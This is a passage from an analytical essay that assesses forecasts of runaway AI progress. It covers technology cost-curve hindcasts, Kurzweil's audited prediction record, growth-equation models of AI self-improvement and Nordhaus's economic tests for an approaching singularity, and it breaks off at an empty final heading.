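In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well six formulas forecast the costs of 62 technologies, using records of 10 to 39 years. The two most important were a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to separate because production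 tends to grow exponentially. One more complicated formula fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it.

They also found that chemicals, solar panels and beer follow exponential cost curves, as computing does, and that computing is unusual only in how fast its costs fall. In a similar data set, the price of a transistor fell by about 39 per cent a year and the price of Japanese beer by about 3 per cent. Exponential curves are therefore common among industrial products, and such a curve is not by itself a sign that a technology is heading for a singularity.

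Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such forecasts go wrong. They used 53 technologies and made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. Their basic formula for the expected squared error, measured against a technology's usual yearly fluctuations, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the length of the forecast in years and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, τ, comes from new shocks, which accumulate because a cost that drifts off the line has no tendency to return to it. The second, τ²/m, comes from having misjudged the slope, and it dominates once the forecast is longer than the record behind it. Real errors were larger than this formula implies because good and bad years come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the formula matched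 the errors well over the whole 20 years.

The corrected formula gives the following typical errors for two technologies with more than thirty years of data. About a third of forecasts would have larger errors.

| Length of forecast | Solar panel cost | Same error in years of progress | Transistor cost | Same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | factor of 1.6 | 5 | factor of 2.1 | 1.5 |
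| 10 years | factor of 2.1 | 7 | factor of 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 20 years | factor of 3.2 | 12 | factor of 6.1 | 3.6 |

The faster a technology improves, the harder it is to predict its price in a given year, but the easier it is to predict when it will reach a given price. Transistor prices fall so quickly that a forecast that is wrong by a factor of six after 20 years is off by less than four years. This supports Kurzweil's practice of putting dates on hardware milestones.

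The test made extrapolation look more accurate than it would be in real forecasting, though. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to drop. Even among the remaining 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast when the forecasts looked more than about 11 years ahead.

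The hindcasts also tested a constant rate of improvement, whereas Kurzweil's prediction depends on a rising one. Nagy and colleagues do cite evidence for a rising rate in information technology over long periods, from which they conclude that a constant rate is a reasonable approximation only over short spans. Nobody has tested a rising rate in the same way on dozens of technologies.

Basing a forecast on production instead of time provides little protection against error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when a time-based forecast is too high or too low, a production-based one usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount. For young technologies, the choice of model can also matter a great deal. *The structure of technological learning* finds that for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and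 oxygen, equally defensible models give materially different costs even when they assume the same rate of learning.

Expert judgement has often done worse than these simple curves. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues, in which curves based on production predicted energy costs better than experts did. Experts have erred in both directions. For decades they forecast that American nuclear plants would cost about a third of what they did, while many forecasts for solar panels and batteries have been too pessimistic, according to *Clean technology cost projections*. Predicting breakthroughs is harder still. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges that MIT's *Technology Review* has a poor record of picking them, and suggests watching components that have already improved rapidly for decades,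 such as computer chips.

### Forecasting the ceiling

The costs in these tests could keep falling throughout the forecast, but the use of a technology, such as the number of phones or the length of a canal network, eventually levels off, and forecasters have to guess where. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) found that standard fitting methods set the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist even after 30 per cent of the curve is visible. Forecasters who fit an S-curve to a young technology will therefore tend to predict the end of its growth too early. Sceptics who fit one to recent AI data and find a ceiling nearby may be making this mistake.

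Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, had more success by combining data from many technologies. They studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that nearly all grew along an S-curve of the same lopsided shape. They used that shape to forecast a technology's growth once it had reached 5 per cent of its final level. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual value, even decades ahead.

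This result is impressive, but it depends on the technology belonging to the same family as the other 120. The researchers chose technologies that had completed their curves, so they already knew that each had a ceiling. A technology at 5 per cent of its ceiling can grow only another twentyfold, whereas Kurzweil's forecast needs a billionfold gain in computing per dollar. The factor of two applies to the central forecasts, and the range of plausible outcomes can be much wider. For solar power in 2050, the 90 per cent range runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16. Machine intelligence has no completed predecessors whose curves could be used to forecast its growth.

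### Kurzweil's own record

Kurzweil has published enough dated predictions to be scored, but the score depends heavily on who marks them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009 and of 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he marked his own 147 predictions for 2009 and counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, or 86 per cent in total.

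For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an outside audit of the same chapter. He split the chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. About 42 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", half of Kurzweil's own figure. Armstrong recruited the volunteers through LessWrong, so they were not a neutral panel of specialists either, but they had no reputation at stake.

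Some of the difference comes from vague wording. Kurzweil predicted that speech recognition would produce most text in 2009. The software existed by then, so a generous marker could give him credit, but people went on typing, so the prediction as he wrote it was false. In many of his misses, he foresaw that a device would become possible but assumed that people would quickly adopt it.

Armstrong repeated the exercise seven years later in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), and the volunteers judged more than half of the statements plainly false. Kurzweil made the 2009 predictions ten years ahead and the 2019 ones twenty years ahead, so his accuracy fell as he predicted further into the future, much as accuracy does in the hindcasts.

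Neither audit directly tests Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 dates. Both count statements, so a small prediction about portable computers gets the same weight as a large one about machine intelligence. Some of his 2019 predictions about conversing with computers also came true a few years late, and a forecaster who is a few years late on AI has done better than most. Even so, the 86 per cent is not an estimate of how likely his next prediction is to come true.

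### A trend that stopped and one that sped up

The top speed of human travel once looked like a clear case of accelerating progress. In October 1947, Chuck Yeager broke the sound barrier at about 1,130 kilometres an hour. In May 1969, the crew of Apollo 10 reached 39,897 kilometres an hour on their way back from the Moon. That is a 35-fold increase in under 22 years, or a doubling about every four years. Someone who extended this trend in 1969 would have expected people to reach the speed of light around 2031.

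The trend towards faster travel stalled in 1969, and no crew has travelled appreciably faster since. Until then, transport fitted Kurzweil's argument very well that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off, as jets took over from propellers and rockets took over from jets. No faster technology has replaced rockets. The energy needed rises with at least the square of the speed, chemical fuels store a limited amount, and few people had a reason to pay for more speed.

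Top speeds have kept rising if uncrewed spacecraft are counted, but at less than a third of the old pace. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 690,000 kilometres an hour in 2024, a 17-fold gain in 55 years. It gained that speed from the Sun's gravity as it fell towards the Sun, not from better engines.

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The forecasters expected the best score to be about 13 per cent by mid-2022, but it was 50 per cent.

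A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together subject specialists and "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The institute scored their short-range forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The specialists had given a 21 per cent chance to the result that AI achieved on the MATH benchmark, and the superforecasters 9 per cent. Both groups also estimated when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The specialists' central estimate was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance.

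Extending the trend would have been more accurate than these judgements, but still too low. The best time horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and METR's original seven-month doubling time implied roughly seven hours by November 2026. The actual figure was up to 27 hours. It comes from different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but an almost fourfold gap is hard to explain by the difference in tasks alone. Ajeya Cotra, a professional forecaster of AI progress, had already conceded early in 2026 that her latest predictions were too low.

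These misses weaken a common argument against Kurzweil, that forecasters always overestimate AI. In the past five years, cautious forecasters have had the worse record on tests of mathematics and programming. However, all the scored forecasts were for only a few years ahead and concerned tests that researchers had already designed, so they don't show whether the same forecasters are too cautious about robot factories or starships.

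### How far ahead each method has worked

| Method | What researchers tested it on | Longest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | world population | 66 years | within 12% for 40 years, then 3.4 times too high at 60 |
| Constant rate of cost reduction | 53 improving technologies | 20 years | typical error of three- to sixfold for solar panels and transistors |
| S-curve with a shared shape | 120 mature technologies | decades | typically within a factor of two |
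| Kurzweil's dated predictions | two sets of statements | 20 years | 42% at least weakly true at 10 years, most false at 20 |
| Judgement about AI test scores | a few benchmarks and contests | about 3 years | much too low |

Kurzweil's 2045 date was forty years away when he published it in 2005, twice as far ahead as the longest cost forecasts that Farmer and Lafond tested. From 2026, it is 19 years away, just inside the tested range. If AI chips keep improving by 49 per cent a year, a dollar will buy about 2,000 times as much computing in 2045 as it does now. If their prices vary about as much as transistor prices did, the typical error would be a factor of six, so the plausible range is from a few hundred times to about 12,000 times.

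The record of extrapolation supports, at most, a forecast about the price of computing. To predict superintelligence, a forecaster must also assume that cheaper computing will keep producing better AI and that better AI will speed up research. Von Foerster's equation relied on a similar link between output and population, which held for centuries and then stopped holding.

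## What growth models require for runaway AI progress

Better technology stopped leading to faster population growth, which is why von Foerster's equation failed. A similar link could hold in AI research, because better technology lets people run more artificial researchers on the same computers. For this reason, economists and AI forecasters have returned to hyperbolic growth to model AI research. Whether these models predict runaway progress depends on how fast new ideas become harder to find and how long each round of improvement takes.

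### Solving the growth equation

Most of the models use the growth equation

rate of improvement = k × A^r

where A is the capability of AI and r is the growth exponent. Suppose A starts at 1. For any r other than 1, dividing both sides by A^r and integrating over time, t, gives

A^(1 − r) = 1 + (1 − r) × k × t

When r is below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily and is finite on every date, so A is finite too. With r = 0, A grows in a straight line, and with r = 0.5, it eventually grows with the square of time. When r is 1, the solution is the exponential A = e^(kt).

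When r is above 1, (1 − r) is negative, so the right-hand side falls from 1 and reaches zero at time 1 ÷ ((r − 1) × k), which is called the finite-time singularity. The left-hand side is 1 divided by a positive power of A, so A must go to infinity for it to approach zero as well.

The table gives A for three exponents, with k = 1.

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
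| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |
| Time when A reaches a million | 74 | 13.8 | 4.7 |

The first doubling takes about 0.7 time units in all three cases. After that, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last if r is 1.2, and 15 per cent more if r is 0.8. These differences accumulate, so the curve for r = 1.2 becomes infinite when the curve for r = 0.8 has reached only 32.

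An exponent just above 1 would still make little practical difference for a long time. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that the singularity comes at time n. An exponent of 1.2 puts it at time 5 and an exponent of 1.01 puts it at time 100, which are about 7 years and 144 years if capability is doubling once a year at the start. Conditions outside the model would probably change long before 144 years had passed.

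### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for research that explains what r might depend on. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a measure of how productive each one is. The exponent λ allows for duplication of effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41 per cent faster, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way.

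The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 0.5, technology's percentage growth rate falls by 29 per cent each time technology doubles. With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, so any positive β makes growth slower than exponential. Jones explained the steady growth of modern economies by noting that the number of researchers has grown exponentially.

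If AI does the research, A can stand for the efficiency of AI software, and the amount of research labour becomes the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. Replacing L with C × A gives

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays constant, this is the growth equation again, with k = δ × C^λ and

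r = 1 + λ − β

Growth in the model therefore explodes if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, a doubling of efficiency doubles the research labour, which speeds up progress by 52 per cent. But new ideas also become harder to find, which reduces the new speed by 29 per cent. Together, these effects raise the percentage growth rate by 7 per cent with each doubling. If β were 0.7, the growth rate would fall by 7 per cent with each doubling.

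Some papers use r for the ratio λ/β, which can cause confusion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes this ratio as the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research input. The ratio λ/β and the exponent 1 + λ − β exceed 1 under the same condition, but they usually differ. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. Mistakenly using the ratio as the exponent in the growth equation would halve the predicted time to the singularity.

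Ord notes that this equation models a labour explosion, since A measures how many researchers of a given ability the computers can run, not how clever they are. He regards it as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. However, the model assumes that labour is the only input that matters. Research also needs experiments, and if scarce computing power limits them, extra artificial researchers will achieve less than the equation implies.

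### The same exponential with and without an explosion

Past exponential growth in AI doesn't show what r is. In Jones's equation, if research effort grows at a steady rate, technology grows steadily at λ/β times that rate, whether or not λ is greater than β.

Technology could grow by an identical 41 per cent a year in two possible worlds. In one, λ is 0.5, β is 1 and research effort doubles every year. In the other, λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and research effort grows by only 33 per cent a year. If AI then took over all the research while computing power stopped growing, r would be 0.5 in the first world, and progress would slow from exponential growth to growth with the square of time. In the second world, r would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate towards a singularity. A forecaster could tell the worlds apart in advance only by measuring research effort as well as its results.

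*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) reaches the same conclusion with a simpler model, in which AI improves at a percentage rate proportional to the intelligence of its designers. While people are the designers, their intelligence is constant, so growth is exponential. When AI passes human level and takes over the design work, r jumps to 2 and the singularity follows. Kendiukhov illustrates this with computers that start out a hundred times less capable than people and double in performance every 18 months. They reach human level after ten years, and their performance becomes infinite just over two years later. If designers' intelligence affected progress only logarithmically, growth up to human level would look the same, but there would be no singularity.

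Kendiukhov suggests a way around this problem. AI will probably take over research gradually, so growth should begin to speed up before AI reaches human level, and the form of the speed-up might show what comes next. The recent acceleration in METR's time horizons could be the start of this speed-up, but reinforcement learning could also explain it, so it's weak evidence that r is above 1.

### Researchers who run on the chips they design

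The first well-known mathematical model of runaway AI progress appeared in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, by one of the founders of AI research. Writers often reduce his idea to a simple sum. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years and that artificial researchers do the work behind each doubling. After the first doubling, the researchers themselves run twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months. The total is

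2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

and by then there have been infinitely many doublings.

This sum assumes that nobody duplicates work (λ = 1) and that ideas never get harder to find (β = 0), which makes r equal to 2. If r were 1.2, the second doubling would take 1.74 years instead of one, and the full series would total 15 years.

Solomonoff's own model is more careful than the sum. He assumed that the cost of computing was halving every four years, and that its rate of decline was proportional to the size of the computer-science community, including its artificial members. The model starts when artificial researchers match the human ones in total ability. If each year's budget can buy another community of that size at the starting prices, the size of the community in the model becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with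 a hundredth about 21, so cutting spending by a factor of a hundred makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff forecast that the community of researchers would become at least a hundred times larger during the 11 years, not infinitely large. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped working, and that the weak point in his was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling.

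Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tested how much of this depends on optimistic assumptions. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. Speed then follows Moore's law if people add knowledge at a steady pace, but reaches a singularity if computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed. Part of the curve leading up to the singularity "might be mistaken for exponential".

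Moravec called his assumption "surely too optimistic", since much new knowledge replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it. He then tried weaker assumptions. His model still produced a singularity when computing power grew only with the square of knowledge, but not when it was proportional to knowledge. The explosion therefore requires some kind of increasing return, though it doesn't require every discovery to multiply the effect of all the others.

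### Improvement in rounds

These equations treat progress as continuous, as though each tiny improvement immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

He argues that if every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite on that date, however large the additions are. For example, a system that starts at 1 and adds A² to its capability in each round goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the corresponding continuous equation, with r = 2, A becomes infinite after one unit of time, when the system that improves in rounds has only reached 2.

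A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation times must have a finite sum, as Solomonoff's 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … does. Generation times can shrink towards zero too slowly to meet this condition. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit. Ord proves that, when progress comes in rounds, there is a singularity if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and A grows past every finite level as the rounds continue.

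The size of the improvement in each round hardly matters to this result. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. This process has a singularity, although A gains just 10 in the first 12,000 or so rounds. If the nth round instead takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A, there is no singularity, although A becomes enormous within a few rounds. We therefore can't infer how fast A grows for most of the time from whether the process has a singularity.

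This result also means that shrinking doubling times do not by themselves imply a singularity. A doubling time depends on both the generation time and the size of the gain in each generation, so it can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after is super-exponential, but it never reaches a singularity if the pattern continues. Ord proposes that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which published benchmark scores do not show.

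### Kurzweil's preferred equation

Even with continuous progress, growth can be super-exponential without a singularity, as on Kurzweil's double-exponential curve. One equation that produces such a curve is

rate of improvement = A × log(A)

Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord suggests that such growth might describe a population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as the population grows, because they learn from one another. Only a narrow range of equations produces it when progress is continuous, but if progress comes in rounds with a minimum length, no super-exponential growth can become infinite in a finite time.

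Kurzweil argued for this equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec because he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

His alternative equation still produces very fast growth. If A starts at 2, with the same unit of time as in the table, it passes a million at time 3 and reaches about 5 × 10⁴⁴ at time 5. Nothing real becomes infinite, but that objection doesn't count against a forecast of very fast growth.

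### How a model can fail and still be useful

Researchers who use these models generally expect them to describe only part of the path, but that part could include a very large gain. In the last row of the table, where r = 1.2, A reaches a million at time 4.7, which is 94 per cent of the time to the singularity. A model that broke down at that level would be wrong that A becomes infinite, but its forecast of a millionfold gain would still be correct.

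Ord thinks generation times will probably stop shrinking before AI reaches its highest possible capability. Some improvements take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that organises its own work, but they affect only a small part of the system. Better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore sketches four stages. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth becomes super-exponential as AI takes over the research and generation times shrink. When they stop shrinking, growth settles into a new, faster exponential, and eventually it levels off.

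A minimum length for each round rules out a singularity but still allows progress far faster than any on record. If a round takes at least three months, for example, a year can hold at most four. Four rounds would raise capability 16-fold if each doubled it, and 10,000-fold if each multiplied it by ten.

The fastest stage of growth would also be the hardest to predict, because whether growth has a singularity depends on the returns to research at every level of capability, including levels nobody has reached. Today's returns therefore can't confirm or rule out an explosion, though Ord counts them as limited evidence.

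Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system's success rate on METR's kind of task rose to 100 per cent, its time horizon would become infinite, because it could complete tasks of any length. The system might still be less intelligent than a person in important ways, such as learning slowly or lacking originality, since those tasks don't test for either.

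### Three feedback loops

The feedback loops that could drive AI progress differ in strength and in speed, which are separate properties. Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms and data used to train their successors. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also take over physical work, from mining to building chip factories, to produce more chips.

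| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it can accelerate by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | about 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | months to adapt factories, many more to make enough chips | 65% | about 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years to build a factory | 80% | about 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues say a feedback loop accelerates if doubling the input more than doubles the output (λ/β > 1). They give the software and chip technology loops together a 75 per cent chance of accelerating, and all three loops together a 90 per cent chance. They call these numbers very rough, and the odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

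The slowest loop has the best estimated odds of runaway progress because it depends least on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so output doubles with input even if technology stays the same. Any improvement in the robots would raise output further. Scarce materials could reduce these returns, though Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. In the software loop, all growth has to come from discoveries. One estimate is that each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a wide range of 0.4 to 3.6.

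They expect AI to automate software research first, since it takes place entirely on computers and AI companies can observe their own staff at work. Robots would come last. A software explosion might run out after about a thousandfold gain, and progress would then be slow until the hardware loops catch up. It might instead go far enough to produce technology that shortens the delays in those loops. If software returns are too weak for either, the explosion would have to wait for robots and factories. It would then start at about the pace of AI progress in the early 2020s and speed up over years.

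Three-month training runs also make the most sudden scenarios implausible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as a move from human-level intelligence to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider that very unlikely, and they find that the transition would take months even under aggressive assumptions. Training times could fall below three months as software and chips improve.

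The chip production loop matters most for a forecast of expansion into space, because it is the only one in which AI expands physical industry. A software explosion alone would make AI much better without adding industrial capacity such as power stations.

### Chalmers's argument for superintelligence

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out Good's argument in explicit steps. He uses AI for machines at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for machines more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows that "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines, could prevent this.

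Chalmers supports the first step by arguing that the brain is a machine that people could eventually emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argues that people can usually extend the methods that might produce AI. If a learning algorithm reaches human level, its designers can improve the algorithm or train it longer.

The third step of Chalmers's argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gains halve with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started. Chalmers considers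 diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

The thesis does not include a timescale. At two years per generation, those 49 generations would take 98 years. Chalmers therefore separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers shorten the time each generation needs, and notes that either could happen without the other. If each generation also took half as long as the one before, all 49 would fit within four years. In terms of Ord's theorem, the shrinking generation times create the singularity, and the 10 per cent gains only have to continue.

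Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for, say, one type of AI over a hundred generations, not for every possible system or without limit. He also shows that the argument needs only an ability that helps to increase itself, perhaps programming, and some connection between that ability and others that people care about. It doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence.

But his evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggests that gains of 10 per cent would lead to breakthroughs and so to larger gains in the next generation. His example is Alan Turing, whose small advantage over an average person in designing things made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

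### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that the example comes from a single moment, when computing had hardly begun and the easiest discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns stay high through many generations of improvement. He also argues that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and the machines he designed had no obvious ability to design anything.

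These criticisms succeed against Chalmers's example. Thorstad goes further and argues that the growth assumption is improbable in itself, so anyone who makes it needs unusually strong evidence. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. Clever machines would face the same difficulty, and even a slow decline in research productivity compounds into a large one over many rounds.

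But the models already include this decline in productivity as the exponent β, and r can still exceed 1 if research labour grows fast enough to compensate. Labour and difficulty compound over the same rounds, so compounding doesn't favour either side. Economists find falling research productivity in many fields, which shows that β is above zero, but Thorstad would need evidence that β is greater than λ.

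Thorstad argues that a process can go no faster than its slowest parts allow. If nine-tenths of the work can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Like Ord's minimum generation time, this is a good argument against a singularity. It is a weaker argument against disruption because, as Ord points out, a tenfold acceleration would bring a decade of ordinary AI progress every year. Thorstad also raises physical limits, which would eventually end the growth, but their effect depends on how far away they are. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software alone has room for a trillionfold increase.

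Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance, citing chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In the game examples, this depends on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that showed consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take humans, has since shown such growth, but it isn't obviously a better measure of intelligence than a chess rating.

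Thorstad rejects a demanding version of the hypothesis, in which growth accelerates until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The forecast could hold with less growth than that. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to the philosophical critics, judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that AI systems could quickly improve themselves enough to create new safety problems. Such a burst requires only that r exceed 1 over a limited range, or that research speed increase greatly once while r is below 1.

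## What economic data say about an approaching singularity

If AI were starting to speed up production in general, the change should appear in national economic statistics. Nordhaus looked for it in American data, using a growth model to work out which figures should rise or fall.

### Why cheap computing need not speed up growth

Computing could become almost free without making the economy grow much faster, because nearly everything people buy also takes labour, energy and materials. A restaurant with free computing still needs cooks and food. The effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as computing, can replace another, such as labour.

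If the elasticity is above 1, businesses buy so much more computing as it gets cheaper that computing takes up a rising share of their costs. Each further improvement then affects a larger part of the economy, and growth speeds up. If the elasticity is below 1, the price of computing falls faster than its use rises, so its share of costs shrinks. Growth then depends increasingly on the inputs that are still scarce.

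Nordhaus reduces the economy to two inputs, information capital and labour, with labour standing for everything that isn't information. In his model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is proportional to

X^((σ − 1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity and X is effective capital per worker, counting a machine that is twice as good as two machines. If σ is 1.25, a tenfold rise in X increases the ratio by 58 per cent. If σ is 0.8, the same rise cuts it by 44 per cent. With a low enough elasticity, even unlimited computing would achieve little. If σ is 0.5 and capital starts with 40 per cent of income, infinitely effective capital would raise output by two-thirds, once.

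### An explosion after seventy years

To see how fast growth could become, Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Capital gradually replaces labour until output is almost proportional to effective capital. Because the economy invests part of its output in more capital, and that capital keeps improving, the growth rate rises even though the pace of innovation stays the same, and it "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

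By year 80, wages are also growing by 200 per cent a year. Nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, but wages still rise this fast because labour's tiny share comes from an enormous output. The curve approaches a double exponential, the kind Kurzweil fitted to computing, so it never becomes infinite.

Nordhaus says the singularity has arrived when the economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, calculates that ten years at that rate would produce roughly 90 years of progress at the twentieth-century pace.

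### Six tests

The first test is whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, and economists disagree about whether it is. Estimates that Nordhaus collected include 0.7 for American manufacturing and about 1.25 in a recent global study. In his model, the lower figure leads to stagnation and the higher one to explosive growth. His own estimate for American business from 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if technological change favoured neither input, and 0.66 if it steadily favoured one of them. He calls the result ambiguous. For information capital alone, the elasticity was above 1 over the long run, but for computers it fell to about 0.6 after 2000.

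If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should also be rising. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, grew fastest in the 1950s and slowed sharply after 1970. It grew by 1.0 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014, so this test was clearly negative.

The third test, a rising share of income for capital, was positive. Capital's share had grown by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by nearly 0.5 since 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share reaches 80 per cent. At the faster rate, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus warned that some of the rise might come from housing or measurement errors.

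The stock of capital had been slowly shrinking relative to output since 1960. If machines were taking over production, it should have been growing faster than output, by a widening margin. On the fifth test, the other positive one, information capital made up a growing share of total capital, mostly because of software and research. The share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen. By his extrapolation, information capital would need more than a century to reach 80 per cent of the capital stock.

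The last test addresses a complaint from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss most of the benefits of digital technology. If statisticians underestimated how much airlines' computers had improved, airlines would seem to produce more from the same inputs, and their measured productivity would rise. Nordhaus looked for such unexplained productivity gains across industries from 1987 to 2014. Only the computer and electronics industry stood out, with gains of 8 per cent a year.

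This check does not cover consumer purchases. Nordhaus estimates that consumers' spending on information technology is about 2.5 per cent of GDP, and says that underestimating productivity growth there by 10 per cent a year would hide only 0.025 percentage points of growth in the whole economy. He made an arithmetical slip, and the correct figure is 0.25 percentage points. That would be a sizeable addition to growth of 1.0 per cent, but nowhere near a singularity.

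Two of the six tests were positive, and both put the singularity about a century away or later. In the version published in 2021, Nordhaus calls the conclusion "tentative" and presents the tests as a way to get early warning. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists two further signs from that version. If a singularity were approaching, the price of capital other than computers should be falling fast and wage growth should be accelerating, but the price was falling slowly and wage growth was slowing down.

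### The tests in 2026

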